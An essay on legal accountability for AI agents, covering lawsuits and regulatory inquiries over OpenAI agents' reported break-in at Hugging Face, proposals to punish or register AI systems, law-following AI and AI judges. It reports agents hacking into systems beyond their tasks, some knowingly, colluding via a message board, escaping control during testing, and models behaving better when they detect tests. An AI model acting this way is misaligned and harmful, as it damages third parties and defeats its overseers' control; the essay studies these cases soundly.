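Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a case against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it acted because Hugging Face was not doing so.

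LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or *causing* someone else to access it. The ban on causing access fits a developer better than the CFAA's wording does. LASST alleges that the agents knowingly got into Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' safeguards and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended.

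LASST could therefore prove knowledge either by persuading the court to count the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, which would be a major change in the law, or by showing what OpenAI's staff knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses the company of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control. The published evidence supports a weaker claim, that different employees knew about different parts of the problem. The agents' written reasoning would help more with the first approach, because it shows that some agents recognised they were hacking. Section 1714.46 helps LASST if OpenAI argues that the agents acted alone, but it does not prove what OpenAI's staff knew.

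LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it also has to show that it suffered an injury itself. It does not own the computers that the agents entered, but it claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. OpenAI could still argue that briefing people about AI incidents is already part of LASST's job.

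LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI already has that obligation, so the order's main effect would be that another break-in could put it in contempt of court. LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the case is at an early stage.

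### California's own case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on 16 November. The state also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but it does not have to show that it was itself injured. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a community shares.

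The state can therefore win without proving that OpenAI is a hacker. It could compare OpenAI's assurances about strict control and constant oversight with the missed warnings of May and June. The nuisance claim is riskier, because the state would have to show that a risk to everyone with an internet connection is a substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights.

OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Losing control of an agent can be much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, so the count does not imply 80 similar break-ins. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation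 by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The total depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
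| Each recovered action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each misled user, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The number of users in the last row is invented, but California courts have sometimes counted violations this way, by the number of people a company deceived. A judge also has some discretion over the amount. The fine in the first row would hardly affect OpenAI, so the injunction and the publicity could matter more.

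OpenAI complains that the lawsuit appears to single it out, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also argues that "every major AI lab" faces the same problem, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). This is a poor defence to a claim about misleading statements, since other companies' incidents do not make OpenAI's statements true. It is more relevant to negligence, where courts look at what careful companies in the same position do, though a problem shared by every major lab could mean that the whole industry is careless.

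Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no American agency has. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

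The Commission's AI Office has started by sending formal requests for information, after finding the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to leading providers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

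Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg article cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. It has publicly confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing both companies' replies.

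Both companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. The Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as the first test of whether the law covers models that escape from a laboratory.

The Commission could answer that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with its thinking raised with Bloomberg. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have little effect.

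The Commission could also concentrate on models that were already products, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was on the European market at the time, the exemption for testing before release would not obviously cover it. The Commission would then have a stronger legal case, but about a much smaller part of the attack.

### Reporting duties and pending bills

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

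The law did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. According to KQED, the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong, though he had to negotiate its terms with the governor.

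New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

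The audits may be more useful than the shorter deadline. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January 2026 break-in. A deadline that starts on discovery would not have made the company look sooner, but an auditor might have asked whether anyone was checking the transcripts.

Three federal proposals would go further, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

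| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act's approval rule alone would not have stopped the July attack, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The SAFE AI Act fits that case much better. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, and the Act's liability rule would have given Hugging Face a claim that did not depend on anyone's intent. But even if Congress passed the Act, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

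Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

### The accountability gaps

The cases so far suggest six situations in which a harm could leave nobody who can realistically be made to answer for it.

- No guilty mind. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were hacking, but there is no public evidence that any employee intended it. This mainly blocks criminal charges, and negligence or consumer protection law may still apply.
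- Many contributors. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the internet connection in the April tests. A victim might have to sue both to learn which of them should have checked, and the cost could exceed the loss.
- Unknown operator. Hugging Face knew that its intruder was an AI system but not whose. OpenAI eventually came forward, whereas someone running public weights on a private machine might never do so.
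- An operator who cannot pay. The Australian user's agent allegedly took one place in a fitness class. If a similar agent disabled the booking system of a large chain, the user could owe far more than most people own. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would be one answer.
- Reliance on self-reporting. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. OpenAI disclosed 27 losses of control to the public and admitted to more than 80 only when California investigated.
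- Borders. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal. Australian authorities would probably need American help to obtain the company's internal records, and a judgment against a foreign operator with no local assets could be hard to enforce.

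## Arguments over punishing the AI system itself

Some legal scholars would fill gaps like these by charging the AI system itself. No prosecutor can do that today, so a legislature would first have to change the law. The case for changing it depends on what a penalty is for and whether anything other than a person or a company can deserve one.

### Hallevy's three models

Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor, is probably the best-known defender of punishing the AI system itself. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he proposed three models of liability, and only the third clearly makes the AI system a defendant.

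The first is *perpetration via another*. If an adult sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs, the adult is guilty and the child is an "innocent agent". Similarly, if the consultancy's partner had told the AI agent to break into the server, the partner would be guilty of hacking.

The second is *natural-probable-consequence* liability, for people who did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it. According to *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019), it covers two situations. In one, a programmer or user is careless but has no criminal plan. This is little help in hacking cases, since most hacking offences require intent. In the other, somebody uses an AI system for one crime and it commits another. For example, if the partner told the agent to steal a file and the agent also wiped the server to hide the theft, the partner could be liable for the foreseeable damage.

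The third is *direct liability*. Suppose nobody told the agent to break in, but it worked out that it had no permission and got past the login anyway. Hallevy would convict the agent itself because both the act and the mental element are present, and he sees no important legal difference between this and convicting a company. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) describe possible penalties in *Till I can get my satisfaction*. Deletion would replace execution, and work for the public good would replace fines or community service. They note that other scholars have criticised these proposals as poorly thought out.

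*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a case in which the roles in the first model are reversed. An AI agent with a payment card could hire people through a gig-work site to do parts of a crime without telling them what the job was for, which would make the humans the innocent agents.

The same paper describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". A human who said that would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement had contributed to the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

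### The Random Darknet Shopper

Swiss prosecutors dealt with a real case in 2015. The art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik had built the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot with $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on random items from a darknet market, a hidden site where many of the goods are illegal. The sellers posted the items to a Swiss gallery, which exhibited them. Over three months, the bot bought counterfeit clothes, a set of fire brigade master keys, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy tablets.

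The public prosecutor's office of St. Gallen seized the work on 12 January, the day after the exhibition closed, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot's Darknet shopping, including drugs, jeans and stash can*. The office said it wanted to protect third parties from the drugs by destroying them, according to the artists' blog, quoted in Vaas (2015). Three months later, it returned the bot and everything it had bought except the ecstasy, according to *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015).

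The artists, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, had expected a charge of drug possession. Vice quotes them as saying that the prosecutor dropped the case on the grounds that possessing the ecstasy had been a reasonable way to start a public debate about the questions the exhibition raised.

Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?* explains that Swiss law regards intelligent machines as things, which cannot bear criminal responsibility. Only humans could therefore have been charged in the artists' case, and the seizure was a precaution against the drugs. The artists nevertheless announced that they and the bot had been "cleared of all charges", and the press wrote of the bot's arrest and release.

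The case often appears in legal writing about AI crime, but it is a poor argument for punishing AI systems. The bot picked items at random, so it was not trying to get drugs. The artists had chosen where it shopped and could easily have foreseen that it would buy something illegal.

### When no human is at fault

Abbott and Sarch therefore invent a harder version. A bot buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from students' online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material on the dark web, and has it sent to student housing, where students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care.

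None of the usual grounds for holding a person criminally liable for the deaths applies here. Nobody intended them, so nobody used the bot as an innocent agent. A reasonable person would not have foreseen them, which rules out criminal negligence. Nor was anyone committing a lesser crime at the time that could make them guilty of murder, as a burglar may be if he startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack.

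Abbott and Sarch use the term "Hard AI Crime" for a crime that a machine in effect commits without any identifiable person being criminally culpable. They expect almost all AI crimes to be easier cases, because somebody used the system as a tool or ignored an obvious risk. A case is hard when so many people contributed that a court cannot trace each one's part, or when each person's mistake was too small to be worth criminalising.

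They wrote in 2019 that no high-profile case had occurred. The Hugging Face break-in may be one, since there is no public evidence that any OpenAI employee wanted the attack or knew about it while it was happening. The break-in is a less hard case than the Harvard example, though, because OpenAI had warnings and can be sued.

Abbott and Sarch would decide whether to punish an AI system in a hard case by asking whether punishment would do any good, whether it would be unjust, and whether something else would work better.

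### The comparison with companies

Courts convict companies, which have no minds of their own, usually by attributing an employee's guilty mind to the company. A court could similarly attribute a developer's or user's guilty mind to an AI system, but the prosecutor could then simply charge that person. The method doesn't help in the hard cases, where no human has a guilty mind.

Abbott and Sarch also sketch a way to judge culpability by conduct, though they call it the most speculative of their answers. Suppose a company learns that waste from its factory is getting into a town's drinking water, and carries on as before. Its decision-making procedures took in the relevant information but gave too little weight to the residents. On this view, being criminally culpable means showing insufficient regard for interests that the law protects, and private feelings hardly matter. An AI system that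 can take account of people's interests and legal rules, but acts as if they did not count, could be culpable in the same sense.

A court would still need a way to recognise intent. Abbott and Sarch borrow a test from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends an outcome tries to bring it about, watching for signs of failure and adjusting their behaviour. A self-driving car that kept changing course to make hitting a pedestrian more likely would meet this test. Knowledge can also be tested through behaviour. A system knows a fact, for legal purposes, if it confirms the fact when asked, relies on it in its plans and changes those plans when the fact turns out to be false.

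The Darknet Shopper fails the test for intent because it would have bought legal goods such as socks just as readily. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would pass it, because they kept trying different ways in and some wrote that the activity was outside their task. Claude Mythos 5 is harder to judge because the evidence about what it knew is mixed. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but when asked directly, it frequently said that an attack would harm real people.

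Distinguishing AI systems that cause harm knowingly from those that do so unknowingly could be useful even if nobody punishes the machine. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, compare two medical robots whose treatment kills a patient. One did not know about the patient's allergy, while the other knew and gave the drug anyway, perhaps to save the cost of expensive treatment. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job, but the second needs a change in what it is willing to do, and more medical knowledge might make it more dangerous.

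### What punishment would achieve

Abbott and Sarch doubt that present AI systems would respond to criminal penalties, and the experiments described earlier give mixed results. Abbott and Sarch instead have in mind deterring developers and owners, who have a reason to be careful because an owner loses money if a court destroys the system.

This is a weak argument for punishing the system instead of fining the owner, because the system's value is unrelated to the harm. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $50,000. Deleting the agent's settings and memory might cost its owner $500, while deleting the underlying model might cost the developer $500 million. A court could instead set a fine at any amount in between.

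The other claimed benefit is that punishment expresses condemnation. When a court convicts, it officially declares that somebody wronged the victim. Abbott and Sarch cite the law professor Christina Mulligan, who argues that people harmed by a robot may need revenge on the robot itself to feel satisfied. They reply that popular demand for a punishment does not make it just. They also worry that a trial would present the AI system as a responsible actor on a par with a human.

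Nora Markwalder, a Swiss legal scholar interviewed by Horizons, also thinks punishing machines could make sense one day, if they start making truly independent decisions. The aim would be to show society that nobody may kill with impunity, and the penalty might be to reduce the robot's computing capacity or scrap it. For this to work, the public would have to see the penalty as a punishment.

### Whom people want punished

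Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct evidence on this in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted alone or under supervision. Participants then rated the offender on a four-point scale, assumed here to run from 0 to 3.

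| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted some punishment for machines that they thought were barely aware of what they were doing, but they doubted that it would deter the machine (an average of −0.75 on a scale with zero as the midpoint) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), and a machine without assets could not be fined.

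They did think machines could learn from their offences (0.55), but people who believed more strongly in correction were no keener to punish (a correlation of −0.02). This makes it less likely that they meant correction when they said punishment. Belief in deterrence was more closely correlated with wanting to punish (0.34), but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

Ungless and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a computer program cheated participants out of a fair share of a common fund. The participants gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. This looks more like anger than a considered view about how to improve software.

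Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by an AI system leaves victims dissatisfied. Fining the developer might not satisfy someone who blames the machine. Deleting the machine might not either, because people in research they cite did not see being switched off as inherently harmful to a machine. Ungless and colleagues found very little research on which penalties people would accept.

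These findings do not show public demand for trials of AI systems. The survey covered medicine and war, not hacking, and it predates the wide use of chatbots. Participants also rated punishment without being told what it would cost or what it would replace. Given a choice between deleting the system and compensating the victim, many might have chosen compensation.

### The objection that an AI system cannot suffer

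Punishment normally hurts, and there is no good evidence that deletion hurts a model. Abbott and Sarch start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, which requires "pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant". They stress the word "normally", which allows a penalty to count as punishment even if the recipient doesn't find it unpleasant. For example, prison was still a punishment for the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, although he wanted to go there.

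Another question is whether an AI system could have interests without having feelings. Drought is bad for a plant because it stops the plant from growing and reproducing as its kind does. The philosopher Philippa Foot took this sort of good and bad seriously, and shutdown might be bad for an AI system in the same way. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that real interests require desires and beliefs. His view fits punishment better, because refusing to water a plant harms it but does not punish it.

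Abbott and Sarch also suggest that a court could convict the system without punishing it. That would keep the official condemnation and avoid the question of whether an AI system can suffer. But it would leave the system as dangerous as before, so somebody would still have to retrain it or switch it off.

A system could avoid penalties without fearing them, but it would need aims that a penalty could set back. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that AI systems should have property rights for this reason, since an agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose. Lawmakers would then have to give agents money before they could take it away. Most of Lima and colleagues' participants would probably reject this.

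### The objection that punishment would shield the makers

If a court could convict the agent, the company behind it might blame the agent, delete it and start again. Lima and colleagues note that opponents of AI personhood have long warned of such "liability shields". Air Canada tried something similar when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Pope Leo XIV raised a related objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His objection applies to any kind of personhood, including the limited kind that would let a court punish an agent without giving it rights.

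Convicting an AI system would not by itself clear its maker. Courts can convict a company and its manager for the same crime, and legislators could specify that an AI system's conviction never protects its maker. California already bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The survey gives this reply some support, because participants also thought that the people and companies connected to the machine, such as its manufacturer, deserved punishment. But they rated each one separately, so blaming the machine did not leave them less blame to assign to the others. Monika Simmler, who has been running a Swiss study about a train that derails on autopilot, told Horizons that she expected people to want to punish the driver less as the system took more control.

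A well-drafted statute would prevent an AI system's liability from legally shielding its developer, but that liability could still protect the developer in practice, a risk the Pope's word "obscuring" describes well. The developer could plead guilty on its agent's behalf with little consequence for itself, and a prosecutor with limited time might then consider the case closed.

### The objection that there is no right copy to punish

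Punishing an instance achieves almost nothing if its operator can start another from the same weights. The instance will also have stopped running long before any trial. Punishing the model affects every instance, including those that did nothing wrong. Deleting the model behind most of OpenAI's agents in July would have punished the agents that refused to join the attack along with those that took part.

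Whether it is unfair to delete a model for what one instance did depends on where the fault lies. Instances of one model differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen and done. If nearly all of them would commit the same offence in the same situation, the fault is mostly in the weights, and it makes sense to act against the model. If only one in 10,000 would, deleting the model penalises the other 9,999 for something they would not have done.

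The July attack looks more like the first case, since most of the agents that had spent several hours on the message board joined in. But those agents were reading one another's messages, and the same model might have behaved much better if each agent had worked alone.

Abbott and Sarch call harm to bystanders "spillover" and note that punishment in general causes it. A fine on a company falls on shareholders who did nothing wrong, and a prison sentence may harm the prisoner's children. They would limit spillover by choosing narrow measures, such as reprogramming a system instead of destroying it. This is sensible, but a careful developer would reprogram the system even without a conviction.

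### Why Abbott and Sarch decide against it

Abbott and Sarch conclude that a legal system could punish AI without contradicting itself, but that the drawbacks would be too great. Their first worry is practical, because courts would need expert evidence about how each system makes decisions. Criminal liability also requires a voluntary act, which lawyers usually understand as a movement guided by conscious thought, so legislators would have to rewrite that rule for machines.

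They are more worried about "rights creep", in which an AI system that begins with duties alone might gain rights over time, as American companies have. In 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis warned that companies with too many rights could come to dominate the state. The Supreme Court has since protected companies' political spending and accepted a business's claim to religious belief. Rights for AI systems could similarly restrict what people may do with them.

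Abbott and Sarch would instead make a "Responsible Person" answer for each AI system. That person would have a legal duty to supervise the system, and neglecting the duty would be a crime. The Responsible Person for a commercial product would be its manufacturer or supplier. For any other system, it would be the owner, or if there were none, the developer, and then the user. A company could be the Responsible Person, but if it named an individual, it would have to choose an executive, so that it could not use a junior employee as a scapegoat.

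In the consultancy example, the software company and the developer each supplied part of the product, so the rule would need to specify which of them is responsible. It would also leave the Harvard case unsolved, because nobody would be guilty if the Responsible Person took every reasonable precaution. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about convicting people without fault, so they suggest compensating victims through a small tax on AI, much as the United States taxes vaccines to compensate people injured by them.

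Susanne Beck, a German professor of criminal law, accepts this result. She told Horizons that some accidents with autonomous machines may end with nobody punished, as already happens with road traffic, provided victims can get compensation. That seems right for rare accidents that nobody could have foreseen, but it would be a poor way to deal with a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's servers.

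### Registration that can be revoked

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would avoid the question of guilt. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could have a duty to answer for harm without being conscious or having the right to vote. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, without treating the ship as guilty, when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

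They worry most about an agent with no owner. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner died. If it then caused harm, a rule that relies on identifying a Responsible Person might not work.

Under one version of the proposal by Leibo and colleagues, an agent would have to register before doing business. A registrar would check who operates it and what code it runs, and might require a deposit. Model suppliers and other agents would ask for the registration before dealing with the agent. After a serious offence, the registrar could cancel the registration and keep the deposit. Others would then have to refuse the agent's business or risk penalties themselves. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender.

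Cancelling an agent's registration avoids some of the problems with punishment. It works whether or not the agent suffers, and it applies to one agent, with its particular memory, tools and accounts, so other agents running on the same model can continue operating. In the consultancy example, the software company's agent would lose its registration, but the developer's other customers would be unaffected.

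An agent could try to escape a penalty by copying itself and registering the copy, much as some owners close an indebted company and open a new one. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which agent created which, making registrations non-transferable and putting a penalised operator's new agents on probation. They also describe a version in which an agent's supervisors and organisation share the consequences. That would encourage them to watch one another, but it would again penalise some that had done nothing wrong.

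Registration works only if an agent needs other people's cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in with stolen logins and security flaws, so checking registration in legitimate transactions would not have stopped them. Someone who runs public weights on a private machine also does not need a model supplier. Leibo and colleagues also foresee a black market in which poor people sell their own credentials to agents. The scheme would be most useful against agents that trade or sign contracts, because cancelling their registration would end their business.

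### Agents that follow the law without threats

All these measures apply after the harm has happened. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes building agents that refuse to break important laws even when the person they work for tells them to. The agents would have legal duties, but they would comply because their developers had trained them to, not because they expected a penalty.

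*Superintelligence and Law* places this within a wider field called legal alignment, which aims to design AI systems that "operate in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". One of its examples shows how much judgement this would take. A start-up's founder gives three agents ordinary office work. One collects data from websites and could breach their terms of service, another looks for ideas in patents and could infringe one, and the third writes forecasts for investors and could mislead them. Whether any of them broke the law would depend on details that the founder never mentioned.

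Abbott and Sarch similarly argue that programming a car never to run a red light is fairly easy, but programming it to run one only in an emergency is much harder. Current language models are better suited to such exceptions than the software of 2019, since they can read a statute and apply it to a new situation. But they can still get the facts wrong, and a model that correctly identifies hacking as illegal may attack a real company if it concludes that the company is part of a simulation.

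Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the July attack, so models can already recognise a crime and decline to take part. But the refusals were unreliable and did not stop the other agents. Agents that were also required to report such activity to a person would have been far more useful.

Law-following agents would also need a way to determine which country's law applies, since one task can involve servers in several countries. *Superintelligence and Law* adds that legislators did not write existing law for such agents, and that agents may eventually help to write the rules that govern them. Developers would also have to test whether the training had worked, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test. Still, this approach fits the consultancy's problem better than any penalty. The client wanted a report, and an agent that left one table incomplete and explained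 why would have harmed no one.

### If an AI system's interests count

The argument so far has assumed that nothing done to an AI system can wrong it. Abbott and Sarch assume this too, but note that matters would be different if AI systems could feel pleasure and pain or had other interests that mattered morally. Punishing such systems would make more sense, but it would also be harder to justify, because it would be unjust to punish a system more than it deserved or to convict it of an offence that required no fault.

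Precautions against a dangerous model would still be possible. A health authority may quarantine someone who has done nothing wrong, but it should choose the least harmful measure that works. For a model, that would usually mean locking it in storage, which is reversible, instead of deleting it. The possibility of wronging the model was one of Anthropic's reasons for promising to keep the weights of its released models.

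The harm done by a punishment would depend heavily on whose interests were at stake. If each instance has its own interests, something may be lost whenever a conversation ends, while deleting a file that nobody is running might harm no one. Deletion could be the most serious harm possible if the interests belong to the model. Retraining might not be much kinder, since forcibly replacing a person's aims would be a grave wrong. Investigators who run a model thousands of times to study its crime would also have to consider what they were putting it through.

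Leibo and colleagues think such decisions should not depend on whether the system is conscious. They imagine a family that has spent decades consulting an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. Telling the family that the system feels no pain would not persuade them to let somebody delete it. Some people who regard a chatbot as a romantic partner already experience a model's retirement as something like a death. A court could take such losses into account without deciding whether the system is conscious.

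They also object that people treat the possibility of consciousness as a reason to discuss rights for AI systems, but demand impossible proof of it before holding a system responsible. But there is good precedent for treating rights and responsibility differently. Courts protect a baby from assault without asking what the baby understands, but they will not convict an adult of most crimes without proof of a guilty mind.

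## Whether a human or an AI should judge

When an AI agent commits a break-in, someone has to stop it, decide whether its model is safe to use and work out who was at fault. People make nearly all of these decisions today, although AI monitors often raise the alarm. The case for letting an AI decide is much stronger for some of these decisions than for others, because mistakenly pausing an agent does far less damage than mistakenly convicting someone.

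| Decision | Who makes it today | Time available | What they need to know | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Staff of the developer or deployer | Minutes | Whether the agent might be doing harm now | Restart the agent |
| Regulator's order | A government agency | Days or weeks | How dangerous the model is, and what a restriction would achieve | Quick review by a court |
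| Finding of fault, with a penalty | A court | Months or years | What happened, who knew about it and what the law required | A full appeal |

An emergency stop needs little evidence because it is easy to reverse. A reasonable rule is to pause an agent when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alert is right, H is the harm that a pause would prevent and C is the cost of pausing. If a break-in would cost its victim $1 million and a pause costs $100, any chance above one in 10,000 is enough. Courts need much stronger proof before they hold anyone liable, so an AI system could be accurate enough to pause agents but not nearly accurate enough to find anyone guilty.

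Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff make this decision, but the automatic shut-off the company is working on would in effect let software decide when nobody responds to an alert.

A regulator has more time, but its orders affect more people. The US order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline worldwide without a hearing. An agency may have to act before it can hold a hearing, but it could publish its reasons and let the company answer within days. It needs staff who can assess technical claims, such as the claim that a jailbreak gives attackers something new. Customers need a court that can review the order quickly, because a ruling a year later would not help them much.

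A finding of fault can wait if somebody has already stopped the AI agent. The accused company or person needs time to see and answer the evidence, and a right to appeal to a different judge.

### Experiments with AI judges

The best-known test of an AI judge is Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), which gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on the real war crimes trial of a general who had supported an army that attacked civilians. The main legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding the crimes if he had not directed his help specifically at them.

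The researchers varied the precedent, so that it supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's character was not supposed to matter legally.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction when the precedent supported doing so.

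| Defendant | GPT-4o | Law students | Federal judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the students mostly followed the precedent, while the judges seem to have been lenient towards the man they liked. Only about eight judges saw each version, though, so their percentages are rough. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. GPT-4o had to work from its own summary of the trial judgment, which at about 164,000 words was more than it could take in at once.

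Running one model 25 times is also not the same as asking 25 judges, because the runs differ only by chance. The study's first version, from January 2025, reports that the researchers tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to judge more like a human.

A later experiment, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and a court put her pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law would limit the award to $250,000 and Nebraska law would not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In half of the versions, a strict rule pointed to the state where the accident happened, while in the rest a looser standard pointed to the state where both people lived.

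OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had taken the same test did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and models from late 2026 would probably do at least as well on a task like this.

The judges followed the law in only 52% of cases, but they erred more often by not applying the Kansas limit than by applying it. They applied it in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%. Some of them may have thought it unjust to cut an injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. The looser standard also gave them some discretion, so a few of their "errors" may have been lawful.

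Whether the AI judged better is therefore disputed. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. He added that an AI system cannot reliably explain its own reasoning, since the reasons it gives may not be what produced the decision. This objection is fair but also applies to people, as none of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner still wants a person to decide the closest cases, so that people can argue about the decision.

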